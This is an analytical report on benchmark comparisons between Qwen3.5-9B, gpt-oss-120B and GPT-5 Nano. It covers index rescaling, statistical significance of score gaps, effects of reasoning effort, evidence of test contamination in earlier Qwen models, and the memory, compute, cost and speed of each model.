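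Three other papers compare the 9B or its family with models of similar size, but not with gpt-oss-120B or GPT-5 Nano. *JudgeArena* (2026) tested eight small open models on chat benchmarks, where another language model judges which reply is better. The 9B ranked first on every benchmark, including the Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese versions. Olmo-3-7B-Think came second, with an average rank of 2.2. The competition was fairly weak, since most of the other models come from projects that publish their training data as well as their parameters.

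*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that its open 7B model leads similar-sized models on most benchmarks, including the February 2026 HMMT contest and SWE-bench Verified, but comes second to a Qwen3.5 model on GPQA Diamond. Developers have little reason to overstate a rival's score, so this is good evidence that graduate-level science is a particular strength of the Qwen3.5 family.

The 9B did less well in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which compared models with reasoning off. The Apertus 8B model beat it on IFEval, IFBench and a third instruction-following test. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B loses almost 19 points on IFBench when reasoning is off, so the 9B's good results there probably depend on reasoning too.

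### Why the scores fell later in 2026

By September, Artificial Analysis listed Qwen3.5-9B at between 11 and 14 on its index and gpt-oss-120B at 12. The firm had replaced most of the index with harder tests, while the models themselves had not changed.

| Index version | In use during 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | gpt-oss-120B, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 32 | 33 |
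| 4.3 | September | 14 | 12 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | 11 | 12 |
| 5.0.1 | From November | – | 4 |

Artificial Analysis gives the 9B a score of 14 in *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* and 11 in *GPT-5.6 Terra vs Qwen3.5 9B*. The 14 was probably an estimate, because Artificial Analysis estimates some scores until it has run the new tests, and between versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 it changed only how it judges and scales two of those tests. On version 4.3.2, it still marks the 9B's score with reasoning off, 13, as an estimate, so that score isn't evidence that reasoning makes the model worse. GPT-5 Nano's score from about the same time, also 13, is an estimate too.

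Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b* puts gpt-oss-120B at 12 on version 4.3.2, one point ahead of the 9B. That is the same order as in March, but the scores are now so low that the order means little. The component results for gpt-oss-120B on version 4.3 show where its points came from:

| Test | Result | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 34% | 10% | 3.4 |
| AA-LCR | 52% | 5% | 2.6 |
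| Humanity's Last Exam | 20% | 10% | 2.0 |
| GDPval-AA (office tasks) | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | 4% | 10% | 0.4 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0% | 30% | 0.0 |
| AA-Omniscience | −49 | 15% | About 2 |

gpt-oss-120B scored nothing on tests that made up 30% of the index. These are long jobs, such as a business project that spans several weeks of files or an automated task across several office programs. When a model fails nearly all such tasks, the score can't reveal whether it came close. Version 5.0 then dropped the first four tests in the table, which had supplied about nine of gpt-oss-120B's twelve points. Artificial Analysis now lists the model at 4.

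Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index measure different things. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench because it no longer separated the leading models, and replaced τ²-Bench Telecom, Qwen3.5-9B's best test, with harder banking cases. It removed GPQA Diamond in September. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 had already lowered the scale, and the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below.

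Tests can change even when their names stay the same. Artificial Analysis corrected 16 of the 100 official answers in AA-LCR, gave SciCode programs five minutes to run instead of one, and switched judges on three tests. The published SciCode score for gpt-oss-120B fell from 38.9 to 34, and its Humanity's Last Exam score rose from 18.5 to 20. The 9B's 32 can't be compared with any score from a later version, and gpt-oss-120B's 33 can't be compared with the 9B's 11.

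Comparing a model with the leaders on the same version is more informative. In April, the best models scored 57 on version 4.0, and the 9B scored more than half of that. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that the leaders scored 53 on version 4.3, about four times the 9B's score. The leading models had improved by then, but the newer tests also consist largely of long agent tasks, which small models do badly.

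### Newer OpenAI models

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Nano on 17 March 2026, fifteen days after Qwen3.5-9B. Artificial Analysis now suggests the newer Nano model in place of GPT-5 Nano. It reports that GPT-5.4 Nano scored 40 on version 4.1.1 at its highest effort setting, when the top model scored 63.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index of its own, and gives each score a range of uncertainty:

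| Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 146.5 | 143.6 to 152.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (hosted version) | 144.1 | 140.9 to 149.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 140.9 | 136.0 to 146.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 140.6 | 135.5 to 146.6 |

GPT-5 Nano and gpt-oss-120B are level on Epoch's index. Both trail GPT-5.4 Nano there by about six points, though the ranges overlap a little. Artificial Analysis, however, had gpt-oss-120B 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano in March, so how impressive it is to beat GPT-5 Nano on text depends partly on which index one trusts.

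The difference is much larger for GPT-5.6 Luna, the low-cost model OpenAI released in July. It scored 38 on version 4.3 at maximum effort, compared with 12 for gpt-oss-120B. It also scored 50% on AutomationBench, where gpt-oss-120B scored 0%.

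## Are the score gaps large enough to show a real difference?

Chance could easily account for Qwen3.5-9B's 1.6-point lead over gpt-oss-120B on GPQA Diamond and its 6.8-point deficit on HMMT. The gaps on C-Eval, MMLU-Pro, MMMLU and LiveCodeBench are too large to attribute to chance, because those tests have far more questions. But test settings can move a score by several points, and Qwen3.5-9B's lead on MMMLU disappears if OpenAI's own high-effort score for gpt-oss-120B replaces the one in Alibaba's table.

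### GPQA Diamond: three questions out of 198

The questions in a benchmark are a sample. The specialists who wrote GPQA Diamond could have written 198 other questions of the same kind, and each model would have scored a little differently on those. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

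Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 198 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-9B's score of 81.7 and 2.8 points for gpt-oss-120B's 80.1. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 4 points.

Researchers usually want a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors before they rule out chance. On GPQA Diamond, that is nearly 8 points, or about 15 questions. Qwen3.5-9B leads gpt-oss-120B by about three questions, or 0.4 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time. The 9B's 10.5-point lead over GPT-5 Nano on the same test is 2.5 standard errors, so that lead is probably real.

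This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the 9B alone gets 17 questions right and gpt-oss-120B alone gets 14 right. The other 167 questions don't favour either model, and the standard error of the difference falls to about √31/198, or 2.8 percentage points. This figure is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score.

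Even when the models are compared question by question, a three-question lead in a single run isn't convincing. In the best case for the 9B, the models differ on only three questions and the 9B gets all three right. If the models were equally good, one or the other would get all three by chance one time in four.

Averaging repeated runs reduces another source of error, which is that a model picks its tokens partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Under Wang's statistical model, two single runs of the 9B on GPQA Diamond would differ by a little over two points on average, which is more than its lead over gpt-oss-120B. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, gives the same general warning. Averaging doesn't change which questions are on the test, so some error remains. In an example of Miller's, where question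 difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four runs halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it.

Both companies probably averaged multiple runs, because neither 81.7% nor 80.1% is a possible score for a single run. For example, 161 correct answers would give 81.3% and 162 would give 81.8%.

Wang shows what each method is worth on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, for models that solve about half of them:

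| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

GPQA Diamond has slightly more questions, and scores near 80% vary less than scores near 50%. After adjusting for both, using pairing and averaging together would reduce the gap needed to show a real difference to somewhere between 1.5 and 3 points, so a lead of 1.6 points would be borderline even then. Pairing also requires each model's answer to every question, and the two percentages don't include those answers.

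Artificial Analysis also found the 9B ahead, by 2.4 points, on the same 198 questions. This makes it less likely that the lead came from a lucky run, but it can't show whether the 9B would also lead on new questions.

### HMMT: too few problems

The February 2025 HMMT contest has only 30 problems, so the standard errors are much larger, at 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B's score of 83.2 and 5.5 points for gpt-oss-120B's 90.0. The difference has a standard error of almost 9 points, so gpt-oss-120B's 6.8-point lead is only 0.8 standard errors. Ruling out chance would take a lead of about five problems.

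Repeated runs on 30 problems still test a model on only 30 problems. In *MathArena*, a project that tests models on new mathematics contests, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran each model four times on every problem but calculated the error from the number of problems. To rank models, they use a paired permutation test, which swaps two models' results on randomly chosen problems many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. If it often is, the results give little evidence that one model is better than the other.

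A paired test on scores averaged over repeated runs might well confirm gpt-oss-120B's lead. If Wang's HumanEval figures carry over to HMMT, pairing and averaging would reduce the gap needed to show a real difference to between about 3 and 6 points. Alibaba seems to have run Qwen3.5-9B many times, since an average of 83.2% on 30 problems is only possible with at least 19 runs.

Results from more contests would better show whether a gap is real. In MathArena's tests of gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 Nano, both at high effort, gpt-oss-120B leads by 15.8 points on HMMT alone, or 1.6 standard errors. Over four contests with 130 problems in total, it averages 89.3% and GPT-5 Nano averages 78.4%. This lead is smaller, at 10.9 points, but it equals 2.4 standard errors and is much harder to attribute to chance.

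### MMMLU: the same questions in 14 languages

MMMLU has 14,042 questions in each of 14 languages, a total of nearly 200,000. If these were all independent, the difference between the two models' scores would have a standard error of 0.13 points.

The answers aren't independent, because each question appears in 14 languages. A model that can't identify the organ that makes insulin will probably get that question wrong in French, Hindi and Korean alike. Those wrong answers all come from one missing fact, so they shouldn't count as 14 separate pieces of evidence.

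Miller treats all the versions of a question as one cluster and adds a term to the variance for the correlation between their scores. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages, this nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. If models always got either every version of a question right or every version wrong, MMMLU would give only as much information as 14,042 independent questions, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.5 points. If the scores were as correlated as on MGSM, it would be about 0.3 points.

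Qwen3.5-9B's 3.0-point lead in Alibaba's table is at least six standard errors under any of these assumptions. That is too large to be due to chance, but a difference in settings might explain it.

### Which gaps are too large for chance?

The table shows the unpaired calculation for eight text tests. The 9B's IFBench score is second-hand and less certain, and the LiveCodeBench score comes from the Nanbeige report. For MMMLU, the calculation assumes the greatest possible overlap between languages.

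| Test | Questions | 9B's lead over gpt-oss-120B | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 13,948 | +12.0 | 0.5 | 27 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | −17.1 | 1.9 | −9.1 |
| MMMLU | 14,042 per language | +3.0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 | +1.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| IFEval | 541 | +2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| IFBench | 294 | −4.5 | 3.9 | −1.2 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 30 | −6.8 | 8.8 | −0.8 |
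| GPQA Diamond | 198 | +1.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Qwen3.5-9B's leads on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are almost the same size, but only the MMLU-Pro lead is clearly more than chance. Even that lead is only one or two extra correct answers per hundred questions, which few users would notice. The LiveCodeBench loss would be about four standard errors even if the testers had used only 200 recent problems, so it would be hard to explain by chance.

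Pairing would probably bring the IFEval lead to about two standard errors. That would be enough for a single test, but across eight independent tests, two equally good models would have about a one in three chance of showing at least one gap of 1.96 standard errors or more. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons as well as pairing the answers. A simple correction for eight tests raises the threshold to about 2.7 standard errors, which the leads on the first four tests in the table meet but the IFEval lead doesn't.

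Qwen3.5-9B's lead over GPT-5 Nano on images is much less likely to be due to chance. On MMMU-Pro, the lead is more than four standard errors, even if we use OpenAI's higher score for GPT-5 Nano and count the two forms of each question as one.

### How much does reasoning effort matter?

A standard error covers only chance. It doesn't allow for the possibility that someone ran one of the models with a weaker setting. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-120B at all three levels of reasoning effort:

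| Test, without tools unless the task needs them | Low | Medium | High | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| MMMLU, average | 74.1 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| MMLU | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | – |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 24.0 | 34.2 | 44.4 | – |

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high adds 13 points on GPQA Diamond but only about 4 on MMLU, where recall matters more than working through a problem. The extra effort didn't help on HealthBench Consensus, which grades answers to health questions. The model scored 90.6 there at low effort and 89.9 at high.

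*Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, lists medium as the default reasoning effort for gpt-oss-120B. At that setting, gpt-oss-120B should score about 73% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-9B's lead is then 8.6 points, or just over two standard errors, compared with 1.6 points when gpt-oss-120B runs at full effort. So the 9B is probably better at these science questions than gpt-oss-120B at the default setting, which many people use, but there is no good evidence that it is better than gpt-oss-120B at full effort.

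### Does the MMMLU lead survive?

Alibaba's table lists gpt-oss-120B at 78.2 on MMMLU, between OpenAI's scores for low and medium effort. Compared with OpenAI's figures, Qwen3.5-9B's 81.2 is 7.1 points ahead at low effort and 1.9 points ahead at medium, the default, where the lead is still about four standard errors. At high effort, Qwen3.5-9B is 0.1 points behind, so the two models are level.

It isn't clear why Alibaba's figure is so low. Several of its other scores for gpt-oss-120B match published high-effort results, so a lower effort setting on this one test would be odd. Faulty answer extraction is a plausible cause. If a program missed half of gpt-oss-120B's correct answers in Japanese, the model's average over 14 languages would fall by 3 points, which is close to the 3.1-point gap between OpenAI's high-effort score and Alibaba's.

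OpenAI's score is a better guide to what gpt-oss-120B can do, because OpenAI knew how its own model formats answers. If Alibaba ran both models with the same prompts and the same program, its comparison is more consistent than one between two companies' separate tests, but the program can suit one model's answer format better than another's.

The average also hides large differences between languages. At high effort, gpt-oss-120B scores between 80.9 and 85.9 in twelve languages, but 72.3 in Swahili and 62.4 in Yoruba, which lower its average by more than two points. A model could lead by 3 points overall by doing much better in those two languages and no better in the other twelve, and that lead would make no difference to someone using it in Spanish or Korean.

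### Who ran which test?

Alibaba tested Qwen3.5-9B itself but seems to have taken several of gpt-oss-120B's scores from OpenAI and Artificial Analysis. The HMMT score of 90.0 may come from MathArena, which reports the same figure. The source of the MMMLU score is unknown.

Using scores from different sources has some advantages, since OpenAI had a strong incentive to get a good GPQA score from its own model and MathArena had no stake in the result. But Alibaba chose the prompts, token limits and number of runs for Qwen3.5-9B, while others chose them for gpt-oss-120B.

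Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a later report on MathArena, that prompts, tool limits and connection failures can substantially change a model's score. Where possible, they reproduce the developer's result before publishing their own, and they investigate any discrepancy.

Prompt format can change a model's score. Most chat models expect a fixed template around the user's message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that two Qwen2.5 models without chat training did much worse on the same MATH-500 questions when the researchers used the official template.

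A low token limit can cut a model off before it answers. Balunović and colleagues therefore flag suspiciously short outputs and may rerun the model through another provider.

In MathArena's tests, a program read the final answer from a box and checked whether it was mathematically equal to the official one. A language model also checked the answer, and a person reviewed any disagreement. These checks matter because one misread answer on a 30-problem contest lowers a run's score by 3.3 points, almost half the gap between Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120B. The program became less reliable as answers grew more complicated, so in August 2026 MathArena replaced it with a language model, which agreed with the correct marks on 99.65% of past responses.

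Testers sometimes set the temperature to zero so that a model gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against this because it can change the score. For example, if a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, it scores 67% on average at normal temperature. At zero it always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to 75%.

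### Had earlier Qwen models seen the test questions?

Contamination can raise a score without making a model more capable. Researchers have found strong evidence of it in Qwen2.5, which is two generations older than Qwen3.5.

The investigation began with a puzzle. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and receives a reward for each right answer. Several groups found that Qwen2.5 improved on public mathematics tests even when the rewards were random, while Meta's Llama models hardly improved at all. Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing back memorised answers. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and let it continue:

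| Model | Test | Completed the problem word for word | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish more than half of the old problems and none of the new ones. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, but random rewards didn't.

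*Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that Qwen2.5 may have seen the mathematics tests but disputes that contamination is the whole explanation. The researchers found no sign of contamination in two parts of KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and both models in the study also did well on those parts, so a high score can simply mean that a model is good at the task.

Anand (2026) found in *How Much Is Left Matters* that the completion test can give false alarms, because the end of a problem is sometimes easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem in two recent AIME contests, seven models completed 8.6% of them exactly, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 60% or less, they completed none exactly, so Wu and colleagues' main result still holds. Anand then counted only the MATH-500 problems that a model could complete and models from other families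 could not. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, these still made up 11.4% of MATH-500.

The evidence on Qwen3, the next generation, is mixed. By Anand's count, two small Qwen3 models completed only 0.6% and 1.4%, compared with 1.6% for Olmo 3, a model from another developer. But *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3-8B shows the same contamination pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Llama and OLMo don't.

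*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a different method, counting a question as memorised if putting other questions from the same test before it made its text harder for the model to predict. This flagged 45.9% of the MATH problems for Qwen3-4B, compared with 51.2% for a Llama model and 70.8% for a Falcon model. Exposure to old mathematics tests is evidently common, and Qwen3 doesn't stand out on this measure.

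A model's failure to complete benchmark problems from memory is only weak evidence that it never saw them in training. Anand tested two models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math further. The larger was built from the model that could complete 54.6% of MATH-500, but it completed only 1.6% by Anand's stricter count. Further training may remove a model's ability to recite a problem but leave some of the advantage of having seen it.

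### Is anything known about Qwen3.5?

None of these studies tested a Qwen3.5 model, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training data. The findings about Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 are a reason for caution, but they aren't evidence that Qwen3.5-9B was trained on GPQA Diamond or MMLU-Pro.

GPQA questions have leaked to at least one model. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their options and correct answers. It reproduced 34.6% of GPQA Main, whose 448 questions include the 198 in GPQA Diamond (*SOD*, 2026). The other three models reproduced none of GPQA Main, and no model reproduced more than 0.4% of MMLU-Pro. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20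 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

Much less than that would be enough to produce the 9B's lead on GPQA Diamond. If the model's true accuracy were about 80%, the same as gpt-oss-120B's, it would get about 80% of the memorised questions right anyway, so memorising each one would add only a fifth of a mark on average. Memorising about 16 of the 198 questions would therefore produce the whole lead.

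gpt-oss-120B may have seen GPQA too. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, which is after GPQA came out, and describes the training text only in general terms. Contamination distorts the comparison only if it helped one model more than the other.

Contamination is unlikely to explain gpt-oss-120B's lead on HMMT. The February 2025 contest took place after gpt-oss-120B's training cutoff and a year before Alibaba released the 9B, so the problems could more easily have entered the 9B's training data, yet the 9B scored lower.

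Qwen3.5-4B's results allow a rough check for contamination, because other developers tested it on the February 2026 contest, held only weeks before its release. It scored 60.6 or 63.6, compared with 74.0 on the 2025 contest. Contamination would cause a drop like this, but the 2026 problems may also have been harder. The drop could also be chance, since each contest has 30 problems and the difference has a standard error of about 12 points.

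## How much computing does each model need to reach its score?

Qwen3.5-9B uses much less memory than gpt-oss-120B but needs more computing to reach about the same score. It does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much arithmetic per token, and it wrote about three times as many tokens in Artificial Analysis' March 2026 tests. Multiplying the two gives roughly four to six times as much computing.

### Memory

gpt-oss-120B has about 12 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B. Ratios of 13 and 13.5 also circulate, probably because people divide the rounded numbers in the names (120 by 9 is 13.3).

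The ratio in memory is different because the two companies store their parameters in different formats. A model's size in gigabytes is its parameter count in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Alibaba uses 16 bits, so the 9B takes up 9.7 × 16 / 8, or 19.4 gigabytes.

gpt-oss-120B would take up 234 gigabytes at 16 bits, but OpenAI released it already compressed. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, the compressed experts hold more than 90% of the parameters, while the attention layers, the routers and the tables that convert between tokens and numbers stay uncompressed. The whole file is about 65 gigabytes (61 gibibytes), an average of 4.5 bits per parameter.

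| Model and format | Memory for the parameters | gpt-oss-120B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B at 16 bits, as released | 19 GB | 3.4 times as much |
| Qwen3.5-9B at 8 bits | 10 GB | 6.7 times as much |
| Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits | 6 GB | 11 times as much |
| gpt-oss-120B, as released | 65 GB | – |

The 6-gigabyte figure is Artificial Analysis' estimate. The formula gives 4.9 gigabytes, and the difference is probably working space and some parts of the model that stay at higher precision.

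As released, the 9B needs a little under a third of the memory gpt-oss-120B does, rather than a twelfth. gpt-oss-120B runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), while the 9B at 16 bits fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

Both models also need memory to store information about past tokens. This storage grows with the length of the text in 8 of Qwen3.5-9B's layers and 18 of gpt-oss-120B's.

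### Do the scores hold after compression?

The 9B's published scores probably come from the 19-gigabyte, 16-bit version. No company was hosting the model when Artificial Analysis published its results in March, so the firm presumably ran that version itself. Alibaba had released 4-bit versions of its larger Qwen3.5 models but not of the four small ones, so laptop users had to rely on versions compressed by others. gpt-oss-120B's standard version is already compressed, so people test and run the same model.

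Tests on two Nvidia models suggest that good 4-bit compression lowers scores only slightly. Nvidia found that the 4-bit version of its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super kept a median of 99.8% of the 16-bit version's accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is more than four times the size of gpt-oss-120B, and measured 47.7 on its index at 4 bits and 48.2 at 16 bits.

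The 9B may not do as well in the 4-bit format, because it is a small dense model that would be compressed after training. Both Nvidia models are far larger, and Nvidia did most of Nemotron 3 Super's initial training in that format, so the model was adapted to it from the start. Even a loss of about 1%, like Nemotron 3 Ultra's, would take 0.8 points off the 9B's 81.7 on GPQA Diamond, which is half its lead over gpt-oss-120B. Confirming that the laptop version beats gpt-oss-120B on that benchmark therefore requires testing that version.

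### Work per token

For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. gpt-oss-120B has 5.1 billion active parameters, so it needs about 10 billion operations per token. Qwen3.5-9B has fewer parameters in total but needs about 19 billion operations, 1.9 times as many, if all 9.7 billion of its parameters count as active.

This slightly overstates the difference, because the 9B's vision components do nothing when it writes text. The 9B has about 7.9 billion active parameters by OpenAI's counting rule, which makes the ratio 1.5.

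The estimate leaves out the computing used for attention, which depends on how much text came before, and for training. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how it trained the 9B, so we can't compare the two models' training compute.

The biggest omission is the time a processor spends fetching parameters from memory, which is usually longer than the time spent on arithmetic when the model writes for a single user. The size of gpt-oss-120B's file implies that its experts hold about 115 billion parameters. Four of every 128 experts run for each token, so the processor reads 3.6 billion of these parameters at 4.25 bits each and about 1.5 billion others at 16 bits, or roughly 5 gigabytes. Qwen3.5-9B requires about 16 gigabytes per token at 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, it requires about as much as gpt-oss-120B.

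The 9B compares better when serving many users at once. One read of a dense model's parameters serves all of them, but a mixture of experts sends different users' tokens to different experts, so the processor has to read more of the model.

Active parameters alone predicted speed poorly in a test by Artificial Analysis. The firm ran several models on the same Nvidia B200 processors, with eight users per processor, 50,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Nemotron 3 Super has 12.7 billion active parameters, 2.5 times as many as gpt-oss-120B, but its throughput was 11% higher. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has about 10 billion active parameters, and its throughput was 40% lower than Nemotron's and about a third lower than gpt-oss-120B's. It was probably slower partly because it ran at 16-bit precision, while the other two ran at about 4-bit.

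The 9B was not included in that test. The most closely related model tested performed about two-thirds as well as gpt-oss-120B, compared with the half expected from parameter counts alone, so "twice the work" is only a rough guide to a host's cost per token.

### Tokens per answer

The number of tokens each model writes makes a bigger difference. Artificial Analysis counted about 260 million output tokens for the 9B on version 4.0 of its index, compared with 98 million for Qwen3.5-27B and 86 million for Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter flagship. Among the other small models, the 4B wrote 240 million, the 2B 390 million and the 0.8B 230 million. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the best models of the time, wrote 57 million.

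The token count for gpt-oss-120B has to be estimated from another model's. In the same month, Artificial Analysis reported that Nemotron 3 Super used 110 million tokens, "around 40% more" than gpt-oss-120B at high effort, which puts gpt-oss-120B at about 79 million. The index version is the same, since the article lists gpt-oss-120B at 33, its version 4.0 score, and Artificial Analysis was still using version 4.0 at the end of April.

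Qwen3.5-9B generated 260 million tokens, 3.3 times as many as gpt-oss-120B on the same version of the index. An older figure of 21 million tokens for gpt-oss-120B would put the ratio at 12, but it dates from August 2025, when the index consisted of different tests and the model scored 58.

The 9B's count is also uncertain. Dataconomy, which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, listed 200 million in April, with the index score unchanged. The firm may have rerun some tests or changed what it counts. The lower figure reduces the ratio to 2.5, but it is still almost nine times the median of 23 million for open models of similar size.

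GPT-5 Nano used 45 million tokens at medium effort and 9 million at minimal, according to Dataconomy. High effort must use more than 45 million, and it scores less than one point higher than medium on the index.

Users of gpt-oss-120B can shorten its answers by lowering its effort setting. Effort settings have no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, according to Doubleword, a company that hosts the model.

### The total

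Multiplying active parameters by output tokens gives a rough measure of the computing a model needs to reach its score. Artificial Analysis uses a similar measure, which it calls a Compute Proxy. The table shows the simple product for several models on version 4.0, scaled so that gpt-oss-120B's total is 1.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens | Active parameters | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
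| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reasoning on | 37 | 100 million | 3 billion | 0.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 33 | 79 million | 5.1 billion | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 37 | 25 million | 27 billion | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google), reasoning on | 39 | 39 million | 31 billion | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 32 | 260 million | 9.7 billion | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | 42 | 98 million | 27 billion | 6.6 |

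The 9B's total falls to 3.9 with the lower token and parameter counts. The table omits GPT-5 Nano because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size.

Qwen3.5-27B scores ten points higher than the 9B. Its total computation is almost the same because it uses far fewer tokens to reach its answers. With reasoning off, it still beats the 9B by five points with about a quarter of the computation. The 9B needs less memory, but it has little other advantage for someone who has room for the 27B.

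The product counts only the tokens a model writes. It ignores the ones it reads, which are numerous in long-document and agent tests.

Turning reasoning off would greatly reduce the computing the 9B needs. If it cut the 9B's tokens to a quarter, as it did for the 27B, the total would be about 1.6. The 9B's index score without reasoning appears to be 27.3, close to GPT-5 Nano's at high reasoning effort.

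### What one answer costs, and how long it takes

Suppose gpt-oss-120B uses 10,000 tokens to answer a hard question. If the models' token use is in the same proportion as their index totals, the 9B uses about 33,000 and GPT-5 Nano, at medium effort, about 5,700. The speeds below date from around the time of the March index. Dataconomy lists the speeds for the 9B and GPT-5 Nano, and *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article about Nemotron 3 Super, gives the speed for gpt-oss-120B.

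| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B, high | GPT-5 Nano, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 33,000 | 10,000 | 5,700 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.17 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Cost of the answer | 0.56 cents | 0.60 cents | 0.23 cents |
| Tokens per second | 105 | 278 | 147 |
| Writing time | 5 min 14 s | 36 s | 39 s |

Qwen3.5-9B costs less than a third as much per token as gpt-oss-120B but generates more than three times as many tokens, so their answers cost about the same. Qwen3.5-9B takes nearly nine times as long to answer. If the April count of 200 million tokens is right, its answer costs 0.43 cents and takes four minutes.

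Artificial Analysis now lists the 9B's median price at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, up from $0.07 and $0.17 in April. Its median speed had fallen to 58 tokens per second by the autumn, and at that speed the same answer takes more than nine minutes.

OpenAI charges $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 Nano. The low input price makes it the cheapest of the three models for jobs with a long input and a short answer, such as classifying documents.

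People who run a model on their own computer don't pay per token, but longer answers still take more time. A laptop that reads 120 gigabytes per second from memory can write at most about 20 tokens per second with a 6-gigabyte model, because it has to read the whole model for each token. At that speed, the 33,000-token answer would take almost half an hour. Most people would turn reasoning off for everyday questions, and the scores measured with reasoning on would then not apply.

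### Differences between hosts

A model's speed also depends on who runs it. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, a Japanese-language comparison of providers, lists only two companies that host the 9B. Together AI runs it at 81.0 tokens per second and SiliconFlow at 22.7, both with the model compressed to 8 bits. The matching page for gpt-oss-120B, *gpt-oss-120b (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*, lists sixteen services, with speeds from about 50 tokens per second to more than 1,600. The fastest, Cerebras, uses chips of its own design. Much of the 9B's slowness therefore comes from how few companies host it well.

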